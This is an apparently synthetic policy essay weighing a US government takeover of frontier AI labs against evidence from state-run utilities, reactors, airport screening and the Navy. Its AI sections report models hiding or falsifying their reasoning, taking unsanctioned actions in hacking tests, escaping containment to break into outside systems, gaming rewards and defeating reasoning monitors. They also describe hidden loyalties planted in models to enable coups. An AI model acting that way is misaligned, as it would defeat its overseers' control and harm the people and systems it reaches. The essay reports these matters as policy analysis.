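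Under pressure, a president would probably combine several of these. He could restrict exports of the model on the first day, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, and freeze the foreign investors' shares. He could also place a small order under section 18 and occupy the offices if the lab refused it. Each step would have at least an arguable legal basis, and together they might keep the weights from leaving the country while he asked Congress to authorise the takeover. The lab would sue at once. Ward expects companies to resist even ordinary mobilisation orders, because their directors have to protect shareholders' money, and warns that litigation could last for years. Congress could end much of the legal uncertainty by approving the seizure afterwards, as it did for Lincoln's seizure of railways, which would leave the owners little to dispute except the price.

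## Safety records under state and private control in other industries

No government owns a frontier AI lab, so nobody can compare the safety records of state-owned and private labs. In other industries, state-owned and private operators have worked under the same rules, and researchers have counted their violations and accidents.

### Clean air and drinking water

Public bodies in the United States break environmental law slightly more often than private firms do, and regulators seem to go easier on them. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examined the Clean Air Act using records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. It also examined the Safe Drinking Water Act using data from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and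 almost nine in ten of the water utilities.

They chose these industries because public and private operators do much the same work. They then estimated the effect of ownership, controlling for factors such as facility size, past violations, local poverty and differences between states.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule during a year | 9% more likely |
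| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failing to test water or report the results | 29% more violations |
| Paying a fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Facing formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

The absolute differences are small. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals were breaking some clean-air rule. Public ownership raised the likelihood of a violation by roughly one percentage point, while a violation the year before raised it by about 52 points. This comparison slightly understates the effect of ownership, because ownership may also have contributed to the earlier violation.

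Governments also tend to take on the harder cases, such as hospitals for patients nobody else will treat, and statistical controls only partly correct for this. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean-air analysis to all large facilities, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. The figures on water testing are probably the best guide to management, because staff are responsible for taking samples, while a polluted river can cause a health violation under any owner.

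Other research on water weakly supports the same conclusion. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to compliance, but Konisky and Teodoro point out that the 2008 analysis contains several differences like those in the table. A 2018 study of 17,900 water systems over 34 years, by Maura Allaire and two colleagues, also found better compliance under private owners.

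### Why public bodies are hard to regulate

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by arguing that public utilities find it harder than private ones to comply with regulations, and that regulators find it harder to punish them. A private company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a public waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere. If the waterworks breaks the law instead, a fine falls on the residents whom the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close a town's only water supply.

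Public bodies also have political allies who can exempt them from the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court because its Tellico Dam threatened an endangered fish, but Congress then exempted the dam. A private developer could have asked for the same exemption but would have been less likely to get it.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is an example of regulators hesitating. In 2014 the city, under a state-appointed manager, began drawing water from a local river without treating it to stop lead dissolving from the pipes. State regulators had told the city that it did not need the treatment, and they defended the water for more than a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issued an emergency order in January 2016. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had known enough to act seven months earlier.

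Federal bodies are harder still for a federal regulator to punish, because both answer to the president. The Justice Department has long held that one federal agency cannot sue another. States once had little more power. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past waste violations at a uranium plant, but within months Congress changed the law so that states could fine federal sites over hazardous waste. The weakness is therefore partly a legal choice that lawmakers can change. Konisky and Teodoro's clean-air data cannot show how large the problem is at federal level, because only 64 of their 532 public plants and hospitals were federal.

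### Reactors under two kinds of private owner

From the late 1990s, regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Almost all the buyers and sellers were private, although New York's state power authority sold two reactors. The sales therefore provide evidence about incentives within private ownership, but no direct evidence about state ownership.

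Regulated utilities charged prices that officials set to cover their costs, so they lost relatively little when a reactor stopped. The companies that bought reactors from them sold electricity at market prices and earned nothing from a reactor that was shut down. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at those the utilities kept, which removes trends common to the whole industry. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These reactors also generated more electricity.

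The apparent improvement in safety after the reactor sales may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) examined emergency shutdowns and corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The sales also put more reactors in the hands of a few large companies. Davis and Wolfram note in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011) that three of them came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. Any gain in safety might have come from these companies' experience with many reactors rather than from market prices. Still, neither analysis found the decline in safety that critics had predicted.

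Hausman thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could save money on maintenance and leave the public to bear most of the cost of a disaster, since the law caps the company's liability. An owner about to close a plant would have even less reason to repair it. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, which matters most, and had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller incidents.

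Counts of smaller incidents also depend on what managers choose to report, so a higher count may reflect fuller reporting rather than worse safety. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* used data from 2008 to 2015 on French nuclear stations, all run by the state-controlled company EDF. Where local bodies monitored a station more closely, its managers complied better with the rules on declaring incidents, but the study found no significant increase in the care they took.

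### Airport screening after 2001

Airport screening is the only one of these cases in which a government took over an activity on security grounds. Until 2001, private companies under contract to the airlines searched American passengers. The companies paid badly, and staff turnover at large airports was often above 100 per cent a year, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000). After the 11 September attacks, Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to deploy federal screeners. The government hired its own workforce instead of buying the companies. Five airports, the largest of them San Francisco, kept private screeners as an experiment, and other airports have been able to apply to use them since 2004.

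Undercover testers have tried to carry fake weapons past airport screeners since long before the federal government took over screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987) gave early results. Most later figures come from the press, including the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Flaws Bring Criticism*, ABC News, Fortune (2017) and AviationPros' *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007), which carried a USA Today report on a leaked document.

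| Tests | Who employed the screeners | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,419 tests, reported in 1987 | Private companies | 20% | GAO |
| Fake bombs, late 1990s | Private companies | About 40% | AviationPros |
| 387 tests at 32 airports, June 2002 | Mostly the old contractors, by then under the TSA | About 25% | Los Angeles Times |
| About 70 tests at Los Angeles, 2006 | The TSA | About 75% | AviationPros |
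| About 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare, 2006 | The TSA | About 60% | AviationPros |
| About 145 tests at San Francisco, 2006 | A private company under the TSA | About 20% | AviationPros |
| 70 tests, reported in 2015 | The TSA | 96% | ABC News |
| Tests reported in 2017 | Mostly the TSA | Around 80% | Fortune |

Screeners did much worse in tests after the federal takeover, but the tests also became much harder. AviationPros' *Tougher TSA bomb tests raise stakes for screeners* (2007) reports the TSA's account that testers used to put a gun or a large assembled bomb in an otherwise empty briefcase. By 2006 they were hiding detonators in back braces and smearing explosive on shoelaces. This explanation favours the TSA, but GAO's *Aviation Security* had already found in 2001, before the takeover, that detection fell as tests became more realistic. Different agencies also ran the tests at different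 times. The government keeps most results secret, and the worst ones are probably the most likely to leak.

The 2006 results are easier to compare because the TSA tested all three airports in the same year. The gap between San Francisco and the other two is far too wide to be due to chance. But San Francisco's screeners were tested several times a day, and the head of their company said the TSA's own security director there came up with the idea. The TSA then began daily tests at every airport. Frequent testing probably explains more of San Francisco's success than private employment does, although the risk of losing its contract gives a contractor an extra reason to take tests seriously.

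Official comparisons found little difference between private and federal screening. Reports that the TSA commissioned or wrote between 2004 and 2008 generally rated the privately screened airports as equal or better. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared 16 of them with similar airports on four measures. The privately screened airports mostly did better on annual recertification tests, mostly worse on an assessment of how screeners instructed and dealt with passengers, and about the same at spotting fake threats on X-ray screens. GAO warned that checkpoint layouts and types of traveller also affect the results. Contractors must follow federal procedures, train to federal standards and match federal pay, which removes many of the ways a private company might differ.

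Federal employment cut annual screener turnover to roughly a fifth of staff by the mid-2000s. It also made screening depend on funding from Congress. In March 2026, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, screeners had gone 40 days without pay because Congress had not approved their department's budget.

The takeover also left the TSA running a service it was supposed to regulate. Before 2001 the aviation regulator could fine an airline whose screeners missed a test object, but nobody can usefully fine the TSA. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses for correction since 2015, and that the agency had formally resolved none by September 2018. An outside auditor can also find a problem in a public agency without having the power to make the agency fix it. In the 2026 case, the TSA had not answered a classified audit by its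 department's inspector general after five months.

### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has operated reactors at sea since 1955. By its own count, it has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, killing 228 people. Neither loss appears to have started in the reactor, although the reactor on one, the Thresher, probably shut down when the crew needed its power to surface.

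Admirers of the US naval reactor programme usually credit its safety record to three practices that its first director, Hyman Rickover, established during more than 30 years in charge. The first is a single technical authority, an office that approves the design, construction, operation and disposal of every naval reactor. Captains and shipyard managers cannot relax its standards to meet a deadline. The director serves for eight years and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which makes it hard for an admiral or politician to replace him.

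Rickover also held individuals responsible for their decisions. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join his programme, a practice his successors have kept, and required captains to write to him directly about problems with their reactors.

The third practice is independent inspection. Headquarters keeps representatives at shipyards and laboratories who do not report to the local managers. A separate board examines each ship's crew about once a year, and a bad result can end a captain's career. Most of this oversight is internal to the Navy. Civilian nuclear regulators review new designs but do not license naval reactors.

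In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA set up a similar technical authority, because the managers responsible for the launch schedule also had too much control over safety decisions. NASA is also a state body, so the board's remedy was to change who controlled those decisions rather than who owned the organisation.

Few organisations share the Navy's advantages of a generous budget, no competitors and decades of experience with a small family of reactor designs. Its system also has lapses. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. The Navy has always used its safety practices together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

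The Soviet navy was also state-owned, and its nuclear safety record was terrible. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985 killed ten. The Soviet Union had rushed to build its first nuclear submarines to catch up with the United States.

### How much ownership explains

Safety varies far more among operators with the same kind of owner than between public and private operators. Private companies did all American airport screening in 1987, yet GAO found detection rates ranging from 34 per cent in one region to 99 per cent in another. The safety records of the two navies, both state-run, differed even more.

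Ownership affects safety mainly by changing which penalties work. A private reactor owner loses money when a regulator shuts the plant, so it has a reason to prevent faults. That incentive fails for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. A state can pay for such a disaster, but the managers of a state-owned plant do not personally bear the cost, and fines and closures affect them less. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated itself for almost three decades, faced neither a private owner's losses nor an outside regulator's penalties.

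A government that takes over a dangerous activity therefore has to replace the penalties it gives up. The Navy did so with a director who is hard to remove and inspectors who do not work for the people they inspect. Congress could go further than the Navy's system by giving outside inspectors the legal power to stop work at a state facility. Without such changes, the evidence from water and air pollution suggests that compliance would get slightly worse. These studies measure common failures, and a catastrophe may have different causes, so they cannot show how state control would affect the risk of one.

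## How a takeover could change AI research and safety practice

Unlike waterworks, reactors and airport checkpoints, which do routine work under settled rules, frontier labs do research on systems that their own staff do not fully understand. Researchers rely on simple models of competition, analogies with earlier state projects and the private labs' record to judge how a takeover would affect safety.

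That record is the baseline for judging a takeover. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees doubt the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen anonymous sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it. Some sources thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

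Outside testing supports part of this account. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Among other things, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. A state-run lab would therefore have to do better than companies that continue to develop AI models even though they know about the danger and publish a good deal about it.

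### Race pressure

Executives and researchers increasingly think that no lab can safely slow the AI race on its own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One researcher told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If so, merging the labs should make it easier to slow down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea as a mathematical game in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has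 a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows how capable it or any other team is. If a team cuts its safety level, s, slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n). If µ ÷ (e × n) is more than 1, the team chooses total safety.

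With five domestic labs, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, each lab chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 5), or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A single merged lab with no rival takes every precaution. The table adds a foreign rival and a second version of the game in which every team knows how capable the others are.

| Who is racing (µ = 1) | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities known |
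|---|---|---|---|
| Five domestic labs | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| One merged lab | None | 0% | 0% |
| Five domestic labs and a foreign rival | 0.5 | 67% | 72% |
| One merged lab and a foreign rival | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| One merged lab and a foreign rival | 1 | 50% | 67% |

Merging the domestic labs greatly reduces the risk of disaster if enmity with the foreign rival stays the same, but most of that benefit disappears if the enmity doubles. If enmity rises further, the merger can even increase the risk. When capabilities are unknown, six teams with a mild enmity of 0.3 have a 44 per cent chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50 per cent chance.

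The size of the lead also affects safety. When capabilities are known, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, because a rival that far behind has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions further. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival steals enough to halve that lead, the chance rises to 70 per cent, which illustrates Aschenbrenner's argument for a secure national project.

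These percentages are illustrations, not predictions. The merged lab's perfect score depends on two generous assumptions: that total safety is possible, and that a lab without competitors would choose it. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model totally safe, and a president might rush a state project to finish it in time for an election. The game also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that all teams draw their capabilities from the same range and dislike each other equally, and that no regulator intervenes.

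Another assumption, that only the winner of the game can cause a disaster, favours competition. In practice several labs could each lose control of a model. If five labs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one failure would be 23 per cent. The labs use similar methods, so their failures would probably be correlated, which would lower that figure.

Adding teams can make the race safer. In a third version, where each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks but seldom win against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five.

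Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would probably not reduce domestic racing by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow separate labs. Competition also gives labs a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research so that they look responsible. The note leaves open whether these benefits outweigh the harms of competition.

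### Racing against China

It is unclear whether a merger would widen the American lead over China. Forethought expects pooled chips to speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to slow it down. China might merge its own labs in response, or try to delay the American project by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises a broader objection, that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. It argues that a race makes sense only if the first country to finish gains a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the AI would have to improve too fast for other countries to catch up, which would leave its makers little time to learn to control it. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be at least as bad as losing the race.

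They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

That answer depends heavily on the penalty for being left behind. If the penalty were −20 instead of 0, a country would need to be at least 72 per cent confident in its rival. People who want to race believe the penalty is enormous, so the example will not persuade them. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might rationally build a system with a 10 per cent chance of escaping control if it saw a 20 per cent chance that China would otherwise build one. They want international inspections so that neither country has to guess what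 the other is doing. If the government let foreign inspectors in, a takeover could help by giving them one project to watch instead of five.

### Security against theft

Better protection of model weights is the most plausible safety benefit of a takeover. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, grades AI security from level 1 to level 5, and only the top levels are meant to stop a hostile state. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company had reached level 3 in September 2024. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The labs have tightened security since then, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could tighten security further.

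A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects a merger to stop most thieves but perhaps not China, which has the resources and would have more reason to try. Attacks might also come sooner, before the defences were ready. If the project grew larger than all the separate labs combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

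Katzke and Futerman warn that even a successful project would be dangerous, because China could keep up by spying on it and might use force to stop it if spying failed. These may not be the only two outcomes, since a government could prevent theft while letting inspectors confirm how far the work had gone.

Security now also includes containing the models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Governments have long run networks with no outside connection, so a state lab would probably make fewer such mistakes, though a model could still deceive its operators.

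The government could protect private labs in the same way, but someone would have to pay for the protection several times over.

### Secrecy and outside testing

A takeover would let officials classify most of a lab's work. Under Executive Order 13526, the main rules on classified information, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has commissioned. That usually excludes a private lab's research unless it comes from a classified contract. Once the government owned the lab, officials could classify anything there if they judged that disclosure would damage national security. The order forbids officials to use secrecy to hide mistakes. It also protects basic research with no clear connection to national security, but officials could nearly always find a connection at a frontier lab.

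Classification would cover far more than model weights. Staff would need permission to publish a paper, discuss a training method at a conference or describe a model's new ability. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need could read test results and accident reports, usually in approved rooms. An employee who thought managers were ignoring a danger could tell an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but could go to prison for telling a journalist.

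Under such rules, the public would know much less about what happened in 2026. In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, which disclosed a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and data generation but that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A state project might have classified the model's existence. It might also have stopped a foreign body such as the British institute from publishing its findings, and the employees who spoke to Mills would have risked prosecution.

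Supporters of a takeover can answer that public reports are a poor substitute for real access. Private labs decide what to disclose and can change their minds. A government that owned the lab could show everything to its weapons experts and other cleared testers, because it would have no trade secrets to protect from them. Testing could therefore become more thorough even with fewer testers.

That would be a good exchange only if the testers could make someone act on their findings. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside advisers had influence partly because the law required the commission to publish their reports. Testers with security clearances could not appeal to the public, so they would need the legal power to stop the work or a way to report directly to Congress.

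In the race game, secrecy can reduce the risk of disaster. With enmity at 1, two rivals face a 67 per cent chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities and 50 per cent when they know neither their own nor the other's, because a team that knows it is only just ahead cuts its precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to slow down together. A state project would also know its own capabilities, so the 50 per cent figure would not apply to it.

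### Staff

A state-run lab could lose many of its researchers because of security clearance requirements. American agencies generally give clearances only to citizens. They can grant a non-citizen limited access if nobody else has the necessary skill, but not to top-secret material.

Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo traced the backgrounds of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Among the leading researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and the rest elsewhere. Most of those from China seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025.

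The MacroPolo figures record where researchers took their first degree, not their citizenship, and they include universities as well as companies. If a lab had 1,000 researchers in the same proportions, about 630 would have taken their first degree abroad. If half of those had since become American citizens, the other 315 would still be unable to get an ordinary clearance. Those who had become citizens could apply, but investigators look closely at relatives in countries such as China. Vetting also often takes months, and a new recruit cannot do classified work until it is finished.

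The government could limit the damage by classifying only the most dangerous work. It has also made exceptions to its security rules for foreign scientists before. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor for the American bomb programme, while Italy was at war with the United States. But the same programme admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union, which helps explain why security officials resist exceptions.

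It is harder to predict how many eligible researchers would choose to stay. Katzke and Futerman warn that intense surveillance might deter the best candidates. Some researchers would object to weapons work, while others would be glad to escape commercial pressure. Most of Whittle's engineers stayed after the British government bought their company, but left when the government stopped them from building engines.

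Safety researchers also leave privately owned labs. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems and a former leader of its AI safety teams, among others. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave if the company did not pause some of its work. Some of them may care more about what the lab does than who owns it, so a takeover that slowed dangerous work might keep researchers who would leave if the lab were racing to develop AI.

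### Research priorities

Private labs fund safety research that makes their products more reliable or protects their reputations. They have less reason to fund research that would help everyone equally, or that might show their main approach to be unsafe. A government could pay for both. It could also save money by merging projects, because the labs now train similar models separately. If five labs each use 100 units of computing power to train a model, a merged project could train one with 100 units and have 400 left for testing it.

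It could also spend all 500 on a larger model. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a country in a race would be tempted to do that and to move people from control research to building more capable systems. Military customers would also have their own requests. The Atomic Energy Commission had no private investors to answer to, but it still spent most of its money on weapons and weapons materials.

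The problems that worry the labs' employees are partly scientific. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, makes models more capable but can also teach them to get the reward by cheating. Monitors have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which works less well if the model learns to hide it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports Jakub Pachocki's view, published in September, that no lab has solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A takeover could at best give researchers more time to work on these problems.

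*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests how such a project might use that time, though it does not say whether governments should create one. The project would give each promising approach to controlling AI its own team, since nobody knows which will work. It would keep measuring whether the problem was getting easier or harder as models improved. It would also plan in advance how to use AI systems for safety research, with board-approved limits on what those systems could do without human permission. A private lab could adopt all of this, but a competitor that did not could move faster.

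### The power to pause

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models because it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A private lab can therefore slow down voluntarily, but it decides for how long, and other labs can carry on.

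A government that owned every American AI lab could quickly halt development at all of them. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI has promised to support international standards on when development should slow or stop.

Forethought argues that if a government merges the labs to beat China, its leaders will find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. They would already have told the public that speed was essential. Private companies face pressure from investors, but they do not usually have to defend a delay against the charge that it puts the country's survival at risk.

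The 2025 paper on safety features proposes making pausing a routine decision. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency stop, and managers would have to show at fixed checkpoints that continuing was safe. Staff would report on a model at regular intervals, after each large increase in the computing power behind it, and whenever it showed a listed dangerous ability. The paper notes that OpenAI's rules required tests after every doubling of effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic's required them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one.

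The paper also proposes a channel for sending urgent warnings to the top, modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disputes, a representative could present an employee's objection without naming the employee, and the project would have to resolve it. These rules are sensible, but a president who controlled the project could ignore most of them unless Congress had made them law.

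A pause in releases is also much weaker than a pause in development. Some people at the labs think companies should use their most powerful future models only internally. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Staff may use such a model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one, so it could do serious harm before any customer saw it. A secret state project would probably use most of its models this way, and few outsiders would know which ones were running.

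### Concentration of power

Forethought's main objection to a single project is the power it would give to whoever controlled it. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. It would also probably work more closely with the president than any one of several labs could.

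*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how someone might use that power. Anyone seizing a country today needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs might remove the need for their help. A leader could openly order the systems to obey him, or have engineers build in a hidden loyalty to him. If AI systems then did most of the training of their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without any human knowing. A leader might instead keep for himself a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

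A single project makes all of this easier. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the project they were checking, and might not find a hidden loyalty. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so they could not use another lab's systems to watch for betrayal. The project's lead in AI could also grow quickly. The paper cites an estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research.

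Most of this is reasoning about systems more capable than those of 2025. Researchers have trained models to act on a hidden goal only after a certain signal appears, which shows that a crude hidden loyalty is possible, but they have not shown one persisting through several generations of models. Forethought's research note and the paper on coups are also not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar wrote the note and co-wrote the paper with Finnveden.

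The strongest reply is that private ownership is dangerous too. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders within AI projects are the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and a chief executive could do this in a private company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but they have less control over a company's founder. A takeover would therefore reduce the danger from company leaders but increase the danger from the government. This trade-off looks worst if a takeover leaves only one project, because several labs can check each other and challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did.

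Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government creates one anyway, they want private partners, several companies selling access to its models, and oversight by Congress, the courts and ideally allied countries. They also want to prevent any single official from being able to make the most important decisions. Belfield goes further and proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than a purely national or corporate one. Allies would have their own reasons to object to an American power grab. However, he admits that building such institutions could take decades.

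Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. That judgement depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals is less than 10 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 50 per cent might accept much more concentrated power in return for time to prevent it. Forethought also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either approach, one project or several, matters more than the number of projects. Under one compromise, a central project would carry out only the first stage of training and safety tests, and would share models slightly behind its best with companies that would adapt and sell them.

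### When each part of safety would improve

A takeover's effect on use restrictions depends on who can change them. Under private ownership, a company can refuse a use that the law allows, but customers may go to a less cautious competitor. A state owner could impose the same limits on every American model at once, or lift them just as quickly. Written rules would be stronger if engineers also built them into the models and outsiders checked that the restrictions worked.

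| Part of safety | It would probably improve if | It would probably worsen if |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | The project kept its safety researchers, set aside computing power for them and gave cleared outsiders full access to the models | Clearance rules excluded many researchers, or officials moved the computing power to military work |
| Protection against theft | Secure buildings and vetted staff were in place before rivals had more reason to attack | The project gathered every lab's secrets in one place before it could defend them |
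| Decisions and outside scrutiny | Congress gave an independent body every accident report and the power to stop training | The same officials set deadlines, judged the risks and decided what to keep secret |
| Use restrictions | A public law set the limits, courts could enforce them and no one official could lift them | The president or the head of the project could lift them in secret |

Most of the conditions for improvement require new laws or months of preparation. A government that took over the labs in a sudden emergency would physically control the models long before those laws or preparations were in place.
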